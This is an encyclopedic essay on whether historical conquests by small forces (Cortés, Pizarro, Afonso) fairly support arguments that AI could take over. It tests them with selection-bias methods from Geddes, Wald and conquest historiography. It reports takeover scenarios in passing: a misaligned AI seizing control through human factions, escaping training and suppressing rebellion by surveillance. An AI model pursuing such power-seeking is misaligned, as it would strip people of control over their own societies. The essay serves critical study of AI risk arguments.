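# Selection bias and cherry-picking in historical precedents for AI takeover

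## What is the argument from conquest, and what is it accused of?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes. Researchers who worry about it disagree over how large an advantage the systems would need. Some look to the early sixteenth century, when small Spanish forces under Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, with local allies, brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean. According to the argument from conquest, past conquests by small groups show that an AI could take over without overwhelming superiority. Critics answer that people who use the argument select the successes and leave out expeditions that failed or stalled, as well as conquerors who were absorbed by the people they ruled.

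The worry starts with how companies build AI systems. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, developers use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers inside a modern model until it reliably gives the answers they want, rather than designing its behaviour piece by piece. This training shapes what the model does while developers are testing it, but shapes its internal drives only indirectly. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar carries energy, but people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and has no nutritional value. Researchers call an AI misaligned when its drives depart from what its makers intended. Such a system might seek control over people and resources without being hostile to anyone, because that control would help it with almost any goal.

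### Kokotajlo's three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. The post responds to a view that Kokotajlo described as a simple model of conflict in a talk given that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that model, a dangerous AI first appears in a laboratory with little money and few other resources, and to take over it must become stronger than the rest of the world combined. It could do so only with godlike intelligence or technology, so according to the model, anyone who doubts that such a leap will happen can stop worrying. Kokotajlo uses the conquests to challenge the assumption that whoever seizes power must first be stronger than everyone else combined.

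Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000. The inhabitants then rose up, and he had to fight his way out with heavy losses. For the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Smallpox had killed many people on all sides by then. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies and subjugated them too.

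Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but it was in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. Pizarro ambushed the emperor at a meeting, held him hostage, eventually murdered him, and governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital, Cuzco. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

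Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and more support from home than the two Spaniards. In 1506 he helped the Portuguese king plan the capture of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean to shut rivals out of its trade, and Kokotajlo dates the plan's completion to 1513. By Kokotajlo's account, neither plague nor civil war played a part, and in several battles the enemy had more cannons than the Portuguese. The usual explanations for the fall of the Aztecs and Incas therefore do not apply, which makes Afonso the most valuable of the three cases for the argument. His goal was also much smaller than the Spaniards', since he wanted ports and left the inland empires in place.

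Kokotajlo attributes the victories to both technology and skill. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder helped, but armoured men could still die and powder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than any Spaniard. He guesses, as a non-expert, that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning the Spanish had acquired through earlier conquests, such as that of the Canary Islands. In the talk he described military takeover as a diplomatic process. An outsider wins obedience by offering a better Schelling point (an option people settle on because they expect others to) than rival claimants do. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, and the outsider never has to defeat all its rivals at once.

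Kokotajlo draws four lessons from these conquests, each about a handicap that did not prevent them. First, the conquerors commanded a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Cortés landed with roughly a thousandth of the troops that Tenochtitlan had. An AI might likewise begin as adviser to one human faction and end as the real ruler behind it. Second, the conquerors' technology and cunning were only somewhat better than their opponents', so an AI might manage with superior software for drones, cyberwarfare and propaganda, and no new physical inventions. Third, they knew little about the places they invaded. Cortés was following rumours of a rich empire, and an AI that had broken out of its training environment with only a few facts about its creators could also learn the rest as it went. Fourth, they were disunited. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought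 a civil war against fellow conquistadors. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely among themselves.

Kokotajlo's conclusion is much more modest than the stories. He says that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly, and that takeover by a small AI in "mildly favorable circumstances" is therefore less implausible than some people think. He opens the post by admitting that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he added a caveat limiting the lesson to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. Before starting the first, he wrote down some predictions, including one, made with 80 per cent confidence, that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without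 the epidemic. He later judged that prediction correct, partly because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived.

A one-in-ten chance of success would amply support "occasionally possible", but it would also mean that Cortés should have expected to lose. One genuine example is enough to show that such a conquest is possible, and Mexico or Peru may well be that example. But "occasionally" and the suggestion that people underrate the chance of an AI doing the same are claims about how often this happens, which three victories alone cannot establish.

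### What other writers take from conquest

Other writers besides Kokotajlo cite the conquistadors, though to make different points. In June 2023 the researcher Carl Shulman discussed takeover scenarios in detail on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. By takeover he meant the overthrow of the world's governments by force or underhand means, not futures in which humanity willingly shares its society with AIs. He credited the conquistador comparison to an unnamed OpenAI employee (probably Kokotajlo, who worked there at the time) and used it to explain the role of local allies. The Spaniards' weapons let them win local battles, which gave the Aztecs' enemies a force to rally around. Locals made up the overwhelming majority of the force that overthrew the empire, and then gradually lost their own freedom. Shulman concluded that human factions, each pursuing its own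 interests, might carry out much of humanity's subjugation, and that the historical example makes this more plausible.

Patel added another successful conqueror, the British East India Company, which allied itself with one Indian kingdom against another until it held the subcontinent. He then raised two counterexamples, the Vietcong and the Taliban, which came from poor societies and fought with old weapons but still beat the United States. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position they chose, but legal, ethical and reputational limits kept them from crushing the insurgencies. He argued that an AI free of those limits, with access to billions of phones and cameras, could watch every individual and stop a rebellion at once. This is a serious answer, but it rests on what machine surveillance might achieve and does not address how often stronger invaders fail. When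 Patel asked for the odds of a forcible takeover, Shulman said one in four or one in five, depending on the day, and explained the figure by how fast AI might improve and how hard it might be to align. He did not cite the conquistadors in that explanation, because he uses them to make one step of a scenario easier to believe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a different lesson from Mexico in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine an Aztec warrior trying to make sense of a Spanish gun, which I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes as "a stick where they point it at you and you die". They argue that people cannot foresee the particular technology a superintelligence would use, just as the warrior could not have foreseen the gun. AI Frontiers reports a chess version of the argument, in which anyone can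 be sure that the program Stockfish will beat a human player without knowing which moves it will make. This use of the comparison does not depend on how often small forces win, so a long list of failed Spanish expeditions would not weaken it.

The example can even be read fairly hopefully. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, and that he attacked when he did because he feared another European would get there first. A coalition of AIs that expected rivals might strike early for the same reason, and lose. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* focuses on the Aztec side and says that, even with centuries of hindsight, it is very hard to know what the best response to the Spaniards would have been. More recently, *Precedents for the Unprecedented* discusses Cortés,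 as a case of timing and alliances, alongside the British colonization of Australia, where a much stronger society treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible.

Apart from Australia, these writers keep returning to the fall of the Aztecs. Shulman, Yudkowsky and Soares, and all three essays discuss it, which makes it look as if there are more precedents than there are.

### The charge of selective choice

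Critics make the charge first against AI-risk analogies in general. A writer who compares an AI with a chimpanzee, charming when young and able to tear its keeper's face off when grown, could have compared it with a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee is an example of a carefully raised creature that can turn dangerous, but they argue that it gives no reason to expect an AI will, because the writer chose it for the image it evokes. On this view, an analogy can fairly explain or illustrate an idea, but it is evidence only as part of a set of cases gathered without regard to which side they favour. The rigorous method would be to search for every relevant case and count how often each outcome occurs.

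A base rate is the share of all relevant attempts that end in a given result. If outsiders had tried to conquer large states four times and succeeded three times, the base rate of success would be 75 per cent; if they had tried sixty times and succeeded three times, it would be 5 per cent. Someone who knew only about the three successes could not tell which rate was correct. A reference class is the set of cases that someone counts as relevantly similar when working out a base rate, and much of the dispute over conquest is about which cases belong in it. The broadest candidate is the set of all contact episodes, where a contact episode is one attempt by an outside group to trade with, settle among, coerce or rule a society with which it had had little or no earlier dealing. The definition includes trade and settlement because a group's aims can change after it arrives. The East India Company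 began as a trading business, and some groups that hoped to conquer accepted a warehouse instead.

Dominik Lukeš, who had compiled a reading list for people tempted by historical analogies, applied the charge to the conquistadors in 2020, in the thread where Kokotajlo had posted the predictions about Cortés. He urged Kokotajlo to look at "not just where they succeeded but also where they failed". He argued that the Spaniards had destroyed two fairly new and very unpopular empires with the help of local allies, but did much worse against the Maya, whose political fragmentation made them more resilient. The Portuguese, he said, held some ports in India and a few precarious ones in East Africa, and achieved little in Japan and even less in China. Lukeš also objected to the word "conquest", since most people in the Americas came under effective European control only much later. Kokotajlo answered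 that the important moment is when the invaded people lose any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. He had already anticipated and rejected the complaint about selection in his original post. It came up again at the June talk, when a listener asked whether any would-be conquistadors had failed.

Critics who speak of cherry-picking may mean any of three omissions, each of which would distort the argument differently. The simplest is leaving out failed expeditions, including those that the locals destroyed, that starved, or that went home with nothing. This inflates the apparent success rate and can be corrected by counting the failures.

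A tally of victories and defeats has no good place for stalemates, in which the outsiders survive, sometimes for generations, but on terms that the local powers set or at least tolerate. An example is a fortified port whose garrison cannot march inland. People will count it as a victory if they focus on the fort's survival and as a defeat if they focus on the untouched kingdom behind it. Kokotajlo's own list has this problem with Afonso's ports.

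The complaint about absorbed conquerors is that some invaders won but then took on the language, religion, institutions or identity of the people they ruled. The usual examples are the Mongol and Manchu dynasties of China, although historians dispute how far either was absorbed. A study that stops at the capture of the capital will record such cases as plain successes, whereas one that follows the rulers for a century or two may find them governing by the customs of the conquered. This matters for AI because systems that seized power and then took up human values and institutions would still have carried out a takeover, but people would be living under a very different regime than if the systems had gone on pursuing goals nobody intended.

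## When does choosing cases by their outcome mislead?

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they ended, for example studying only conquests that succeeded. Political scientists usually call it selection on the dependent variable, the variable a study tries to explain. Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, writes that most graduate students learn that the practice is forbidden, "but few remember why". In her example, two fast-growing countries share some feature. A researcher who studies only those two may credit the feature with their growth, assuming without checking that slow-growing countries lack it. If the slow-growing countries have it too, it cannot explain why the first two grew faster.

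### Geddes's test on a full set of cases

Many scholars of the 1970s and 1980s argued that controlling workers helped poor countries to grow. They had studied successes such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where governments repressed or co-opted trade unions during the years of fastest growth. Geddes checked the argument against nearly all developing countries with World Bank data, plus Taiwan. She left out communist states, rich oil exporters, countries with fewer than a million people and those in civil war for more than a third of the period. She used the US State Department's human rights reports to score each country's labour repression from 1 (unions organised and went on strike freely) to 4 (unions were illegal, state-controlled or faced severe violence). She then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982.

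Repression appeared to matter a great deal within East Asia, where differences in it accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the full set of countries, the figure was 7 per cent, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. The East Asian result misled because choosing that region meant choosing fast-growing countries. The region's growth averaged 5.2 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent in Latin America and 1.0 per cent in Africa. Even a complete count of expeditions to Mexico and Peru between 1519 and 1533 would have the same flaw if the researcher had picked those places because Cortés and Pizarro won there.

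Geddes argued that the five famous successes gave no good reason to think repression helped. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, and a study that allowed for other differences between countries might still support it.

In *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), a later article on selection bias, Collier and Mahoney cite Geddes alongside *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a textbook by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba. The standard rule is to choose cases so that the outcome can vary. However, Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, reports a common complaint among political scientists that guidelines for choosing cases are impossibly difficult to apply, and says that scholars often admit to picking theirs for practical reasons. Collier and Mahoney also warn that arguments about selection bias can get bogged down in misunderstandings over the dependent variable.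 Kokotajlo and Lukeš had this trouble with the word "conquest", and people cannot settle whether a list contains too many successes until they agree on what counts as one.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose that every successful conqueror had better weapons than the defenders. The share of winners that had an advantage, written P(advantage | win), where the vertical bar means "given", would then be 100%. This would not show that better weapons usually bring success, which depends on P(win | advantage), the chance that a group with an advantage wins. The table below gives invented figures for 100 expeditions.

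| Invented example | Won | Did not win | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Better weapons than the defenders | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| No better weapons | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

All eight winners had better weapons, so P(advantage | win) is 100 per cent. But 80 expeditions had better weapons and only eight of them won, so P(win | advantage) is 10 per cent. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, connects the two:

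P(win | advantage) = P(advantage | win) × P(win) ÷ P(advantage)

With these figures the calculation is 1 × 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.10. A study of the winners supplies only the 1. To get the 0.08 and the 0.80, someone has to count all the attempts and find out how many of them were better armed. If only ten of the 100 expeditions had had better weapons, a study of the same eight winners would find the same thing, but 80 per cent of the better-armed groups would have won.

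It is also hard to tell from this table how much the weapons helped. The better-armed groups won 10 per cent of the time and the others never won, but so many expeditions were better armed that, if the eight victories had fallen at random, there would still have been about a 16 per cent chance of better-armed groups winning all of them.

Leaving out the failures can also make a real cause look weaker than it is. Every expedition that won had better weapons, so a statistician who looked only at those expeditions would find no connection between weapons and winning. Geddes points out that statistical tests on cases chosen by outcome tend to find little or no relationship, while people who read the same cases as histories tend to make the opposite mistake and take a shared feature for a cause. Critics of the argument from conquest therefore cannot conclude, just because the failures were left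 out, that steel, horses or diplomatic skill made little difference.

### What successes can show on their own

One true counterexample refutes the claim that something never happens, even if it was the only success in ten thousand attempts. Kokotajlo offers such a counterexample to the view that a conqueror must first be stronger than everyone else combined, so the charge of cherry-picking does not weaken his argument. A critic would have to dispute the case itself, perhaps by arguing that the Aztecs' local enemies did most of the conquering and the Spaniards took the credit.

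Successes alone can also test whether a condition was necessary. If small forces win only when an epidemic has weakened the defenders, an epidemic must precede every victory, so one victory without an epidemic refutes the claim. This is why Afonso matters so much to Kokotajlo's argument. If every known victory had followed an epidemic, the evidence would be consistent with the claim but would not prove it. The next victory might not follow an epidemic, and if epidemics were common everywhere, most victories would have followed one even if epidemics were not necessary.

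To find out whether a condition was sufficient for an outcome, a researcher has to look for cases where the condition was present and the outcome did not follow. Geddes did this in another test. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and concluded that pressure from foreign powers, especially defeat or the threat of invasion, had directly contributed to almost every revolutionary crisis. Geddes took nine Latin American countries whose landowners and villages otherwise fitted Skocpol's theory, and looked for lost wars that had led to invasion or loss of territory. She found eight such defeats, and only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within 20 years, in 1952. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

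Someone who studied only revolutions would have found Mexico and Nicaragua, and might have asked whether foreign pressure was necessary. (Geddes did not count these two against Skocpol, because a country can be under serious pressure without losing a war.) But they would have missed all seven defeats that led to no revolution, which are the evidence that pressure was not enough even when the other conditions seemed to be in place. Geddes thought her measures were too rough to settle the question, though they cast doubt on the theory. Similarly, studying only victorious conquistadors, however many, could not show that better weapons and cunning were enough to conquer an empire.

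Cases chosen for their outcome are still useful in research. Geddes calls them ideal for working out in detail how something came about, and they can suggest causes that a wider study should test. Shulman used Mexico this way, to explain the role of local allies.

### Wald's missing bombers

In some fields, researchers can estimate what the missing cases would have looked like. During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald studied how dangerous it was for a bomber to be hit in different places. The most informative planes had been shot down, so he had to work from those that returned. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of memoranda from about 1943, works through an invented mission in which 400 planes take off and 359 return. Of those that return, 240 have no hits and the other 119 have 202 hits between them, including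 78 on the fuselage and 39 on the engines. These counts alone don't show that the fuselage most needs protection, because they leave out hits on the planes that were shot down.

Wald assumed that enemy fire hit each part of a plane in proportion to its area. The engines made up 26.9 per cent of the surface but had only 19.3 per cent of the hits on returning planes, which suggests that many planes with engine hits had not come back. The fuselage made up 34.6 per cent of the surface and had 38.6 per cent of the hits, so planes could evidently survive damage there.

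To turn these ratios into probabilities, he needed the overall chance that a plane would survive a hit, which he called *q*. He assumed that this chance stayed the same however many hits a plane had already taken. Sixty-eight planes came back with one hit, so 68/*q* planes must have taken one hit in total. Another 29 came back with two, so 29/*q*² must have taken two, and so on. If enemy fire accounted for every loss, these totals have to add up to the 160 planes that did not return unharmed:

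68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160

This gives a *q* of about 0.85. For the engines, Wald multiplied 0.85 by 0.193/0.269 and got a survival chance of 0.61. A hit on an engine therefore brought the plane down 39 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the fuselage.

In the popular version of the story, Wald tells the generals to put armour on the engines rather than where they can see the holes. Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that the memoranda contain no such advice. According to a postscript, though, W. Allen Wallis, another member of Wald's group, later recalled that the military had wanted to protect the parts with the most hits.

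Wald could work out what had happened to the lost planes because he knew how many had taken off and could make a reasonable assumption about where bullets hit them. A historian of conquest may have neither advantage, because nobody has a complete list of the expeditions that set out, and there is no reason to think that disease, bad leadership and hostile neighbours were spread evenly among them.

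### Where selection enters the record

The expeditions that set out were far from a random sample of possible attacks. Leaders who thought their chances were hopeless mostly stayed at home, and those who went chose targets where they hoped to win, though some accepted poor odds because the prize was so large. Even a perfect count of expeditions would therefore tend to overstate the chance of conquering a society picked at random.

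How much this matters depends on what the count is for. Someone asking how often determined attackers succeed may not want to correct for attackers choosing when to strike, since an AI that wanted to seize power would presumably do the same. The problem is much bigger for anyone asking how well strength protects a society. The strongest states may have deterred every potential attacker, and so be missing even from a complete list of failed invasions. Research on military deterrence has a similar gap when it looks only at acute crises, because a threat that works well enough prevents the crisis.

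The surviving evidence is also uneven. An expedition whose members all die sends home no report, and a defeated society may leave few records of its own. Geddes warns that even a random sample cannot correct for cases that have disappeared. If sixteenth-century states that failed to adopt some military innovation were later absorbed by their neighbours, every state left in the eighteenth century would have it, and nobody could learn from them how much it had mattered. This could have happened on a large scale in Europe, which had roughly 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

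Where a writer ends a story can also change its conclusion. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who drew partly on a study of Chile ending in 1961 to argue that countries would eventually learn to control inflation. Chilean inflation was 33 per cent in both 1958 and 1959, then fell to 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Figures up to 1972 showed no sign that anyone had learned to control it. Similarly, in a history of Mexico that stopped in the summer of 1520, just after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan, Cortés would count as a failure.

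Only a few of the expeditions that leave a record become famous, and these tend to be the ones that ended dramatically, whether in victory or in a defeat like Custer's at the Little Bighorn. A party that traded for a few months, ran short of food and went home is unlikely to be widely cited as a precedent.

The writer makes the last choice, and the best evidence about how people make it comes from politics. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study the American decision to fight in Vietnam. He argues that historical analogies shaped how officials thought about the war, and did not only justify decisions they had already made. The most important were the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, and the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In a later article, *Beware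 of Munich* (2021), Khong quotes a note President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself: "To give in = another Munich." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but could not change his mind.

According to Khong, the Munich analogy appeals to American leaders because it fits their picture of the United States as a resolute power and their fear of losing credibility with allies. It also depends on the belief that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler. Nobody can test that belief, so anyone who uses the analogy can choose what would have happened. Both the analogy's appeal and its assumed outcome are unrelated to how often firmness has worked.

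Memory can narrow the choice before a writer has compared any cases. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) observe in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people are reminded of past situations mostly by surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings. A small group of strangers with unfamiliar technology, facing a rich and populous society, will make many people think of Cortés. That could explain why writers on AI so often return to the fall of the Aztecs, even if none of them deliberately hid cases where such groups failed. Khong's evidence, though, concerns officials deciding whether to go to war, such as President Johnson, who had less time to look for counterexamples than someone writing an essay about AI.

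## Were the three famous cases fairly chosen and fairly told?

### Kokotajlo's defence of the choice

In his original post, Kokotajlo rejects cherry-picking as an explanation for his three conquests. He grants that history has many spectacular conquerors, such as Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan, who may just have been gifted or lucky. But he argues that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all came from one small part of Europe in the same few decades, and that dozens of lesser but still very successful conquerors followed them. He thinks so much luck or genius in one place would be a strange coincidence. He also denies that these conquests were a few successes among many failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and the Portuguese had no other region like the Indian Ocean where they could have failed.

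The choice of Afonso was also a small test of a prediction. Kokotajlo wanted a third example, predicted that there would be similar stories from around the same time, and went looking for one. He had not heard of Afonso until the morning he started writing, and said in his June 2020 talk that he found him after 20 minutes of searching online.

When a listener at that talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar, as Cortés and Pizarro very nearly did. He did not know the full answer for the rest of the world, but thought some attempts to conquer India had probably failed before others succeeded.

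That guess is hard to reconcile with the claim in the post. Two great successes against six to twelve failures would be a success rate of 14 to 25 per cent. Kokotajlo could reply that a party that starved before it found an empire never tried to conquer one. This is reasonable if the question is how a small force fares once it faces a large state. But if the question is how often such ventures end in conquest, starving on the way is an ordinary failure. Not every expedition against the two great empires succeeded, either. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to take the northern Inca lands in 1534 and lost many of his people in the snow of the Andes (Dyck 2024, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*).

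Kokotajlo's point about the two biggest empires concerns targets, and the Spaniards conquered both. This tally is complete but includes only two cases. Even if the true success rate were only 22 per cent, two attempts would both succeed about one time in 20. The tally also leaves out all the peoples who had no empire to capture, some of whom held out for centuries.

### What finding Afonso could show

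A search for successes will probably find one whether successes are common or rare. Suppose that, apart from Cortés and Pizarro, Europeans made 40 serious attempts at overseas conquest in this period (an invented figure), each with the same chance of success. If that chance was one in two, at least one of the 40 almost certainly succeeded. If it was one in 20, the probability of at least one success is still 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. Finding a success is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely if success was common as if it was rare, so it is very weak evidence for either. If Kokotajlo had instead picked one of the 40 at random, finding that it had succeeded would have been ten times as likely if success was common as if it was rare.

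The search still provides some evidence that the successes of Cortés and Pizarro were not complete flukes. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the chance of at least one more success among the 40 would have been about 4 per cent, yet the search found Afonso. The evidence would be stronger if Kokotajlo had written down beforehand how similar the third case had to be, since Afonso's capture of ports might not have met a stricter standard.

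The argument from clustering is stronger. If conquest depended on rare individual genius, we would not expect three such geniuses to appear in Spain and Portugal within a few decades. Kokotajlo infers that the conquerors shared some advantage, and historians with no interest in AI have reached a similar view. According to *Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, an article drawing on the work of the historian Matthew Restall, Cortés and Pizarro followed patterns set by dozens of earlier conquistadors.

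Luck is harder to rule out because the attempts were also clustered. Hennessy (1993) notes in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* that no European power had previously tried to establish an empire so far from home, apart from the crusader kingdom of Jerusalem. If Spain and Portugal made most of the attempts, they would have had most of the successes even if nearly all attempts failed.

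The three cases were not independent either. Pizarro went to see Cortés before his own expedition, and his plan to seize the emperor closely resembled what Cortés had done in Mexico. More generally, each territory the Spanish conquered became the base for the next expedition. This suits Kokotajlo's argument, because he thinks experience of earlier conquests was a large part of the Spaniards' advantage. But if Peru fell partly because Mexico had fallen, the two victories are not separate trials. Peru is better evidence of the prospects of a conqueror with a recent example to copy than of the prospects of the first to try.

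In a later comment, Kokotajlo tested the experience explanation on Japan, which no outsider took over. In the 1850s Japan was militarily far behind the United States, but it had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese visitors, and the Dutch had warned it that an American fleet under Commodore Perry was coming. Kokotajlo predicted that Japan's ruler would not have gone anywhere near Perry, unlike the Aztec and Inca emperors, who let the Spaniards approach them. He then checked and found that the man in charge had stayed well away. This was a better test than the search for Afonso because it used a case without a conquest. Kokotajlo did not put much weight on it, and thought that Japanese unity or American restraint might have mattered more.

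### Who wrote the story

Even well-chosen cases can mislead if the winners wrote most of the evidence. Cortés especially needed to impress King Charles because he had disobeyed Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba. Velázquez had authorised him only to survey the coast, so marching inland was insubordination, if not treason. Amber Brian, Bradley Benton and Pablo García Loaeza explain in their introduction to *The Native Conquistador* (2015) that Cortés used his letters to bypass the governor and present the conquest as loyal service to the Crown. Charles rewarded him with a noble title and several large grants of indigenous labour and tribute.

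Cortés also wanted to be governor of Mexico, but the king refused. Fearing for his fortune and his reputation, he asked his chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, to write a history of the conquest, and Gómara made him its epic hero. This angered other veterans. One of them, Bernal Díaz del Castillo, wrote a rival history in which the Spaniards made decisions together and Díaz had earned a reward. Gómara and Díaz disagreed about which Spaniards deserved the credit, but both told a story of Spanish heroism.

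Many lesser-known conquistadors sent the Crown *probanzas de mérito* ("proofs of merit"), petitions describing their services. *Myths of the Spanish Conquest* traces the idea that the conquerors were exceptional men mostly to the survival of these petitions in Spanish archives. Petitioners asking for pensions had little reason to dwell on the thousands of local warriors who had fought beside them.

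Cortés's letters do mention his allies, but his figures need checking. *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces his report of one defeat during the siege of Tenochtitlan, in which he says the enemy killed 35 or 40 Spaniards and more than a thousand allies. *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Restall, 2021), an article for Oxford University Press, describes what appears to be the same battle. Restall writes that the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured another 68, whom they then executed. His total is at least twice the Spanish loss that Cortés reported to the king.

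Indigenous writers wanted rewards too. Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012) quotes a 1560 letter to the king from the rulers of Huejotzingo, a city that had fought on Cortés's side. Hoping for lower taxes, they wrote that they had never abandoned the Spaniards and complained that their neighbours in Tlaxcala had received too much credit. In the early seventeenth century Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of the rulers of Tetzcoco, wrote that his great-great-grandfather's help to Cortés had been second only to God's.

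Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' most famous ally, fought them before joining them. In *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo compares two indigenous pictures of their first meeting in September 1519. An illustration in a history that the Tlaxcalans presented to the king shows local people giving Cortés turkeys and other food. A map by the Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier, shows gifts too, but also Spanish horsemen cutting off people's heads. The Tlaxcalans were asking for privileges and left out the fighting.

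Popular histories in English mostly kept the Spanish version. Dyck attributes much of this to William Hickling Prescott, an American historian whose books on Mexico and Peru appeared in 1843 and 1847. In Prescott's tradition, a few resourceful Europeans drive most of the events, while indigenous people are either barbarous enemies or victims. Dyck argues that scholars have spent much of the past five centuries asking how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires, and that this question is misleading.

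Since the 1990s, a movement called New Conquest History has used documents in indigenous languages to give a fuller account. In its best-known book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall argues that many indigenous people saw the war as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a reviewer complained that Restall sometimes attacked straw men, and that earlier historians had already dismantled much of what he criticised. This makes the argument about allies less original, but not weaker. Hennessy had written ten years earlier that the Spaniards exploited local resentments "so that their Indian allies conquered other Indians".

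### Who was the small group?

Estimates of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 vary, but in all of them the Spaniards were a tiny part of it. *Montezuma's City Destroyed*, a chapter from an old popular biography, reports that Cortés had nearly 900 Spaniards in early May, with 70,000 allies at first and more than 200,000 at times during the siege. The Spanish share was therefore about 1.3 per cent at the start and less than 0.5 per cent at the peak. Kokotajlo's figures give almost the same range. Restall puts the share below 1 per cent.

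Many of the others had until recently been on the Aztec side. Tetzcoco was one of the three cities that ruled the empire together. Its ruler fled to Tenochtitlan as the Spaniards approached, but several of his brothers and half-brothers joined Cortés, who installed one of them in his place. Cortés asked the king of Spain to imagine what the defenders felt when they saw their friends and relatives advancing against them.

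These allies made their own decisions. In his letters, Cortés reports that some of those he had left at one camp had rebelled and gone over to the city (American Historical Association, *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*). He also writes that the people of Xochimilco and some Otomi villages later offered him their support and apologised for taking so long (Fitch, *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies*, 2004). After the defeat in which the defenders captured the 68 Spaniards, tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating. Cortés could not make them stay, and he could hardly have continued the siege without them.

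The Spaniards still made a difference. Tlaxcala had resisted the empire for decades but could not overthrow it, and the coalition that overthrew it formed only after Cortés arrived. His men also built 13 brigantines, small warships that fought on the lake around the city. After reading about the campaign, Kokotajlo wondered whether victory would have been possible without them. But Mexico is a much better example of outsiders joining a war between large local powers and eventually taking control than of a few hundred people defeating an empire.

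"Eventually" matters here because Kokotajlo writes that Cortés "ruled the place" two years after invading. Restall argues that the Spanish conquest only began when Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521. About a thousand Spaniards were then living among millions of people, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were well placed to take over the region, and campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. On Restall's account, the local powers may well have passed Kokotajlo's test when the city fell, since they could still have driven the Spaniards out, but they probably saw no reason to try.

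Carballo's explanation for this does not require the Spaniards to have been cleverer. Mesoamerican empires usually collected taxes from defeated cities and left their politics and religion alone. Tlaxcala's leaders could reasonably expect any new dominant power to do the same, but Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Kokotajlo might call this misjudgment an experience gap, which is close to his own theory, but it is different from being outwitted in negotiations.

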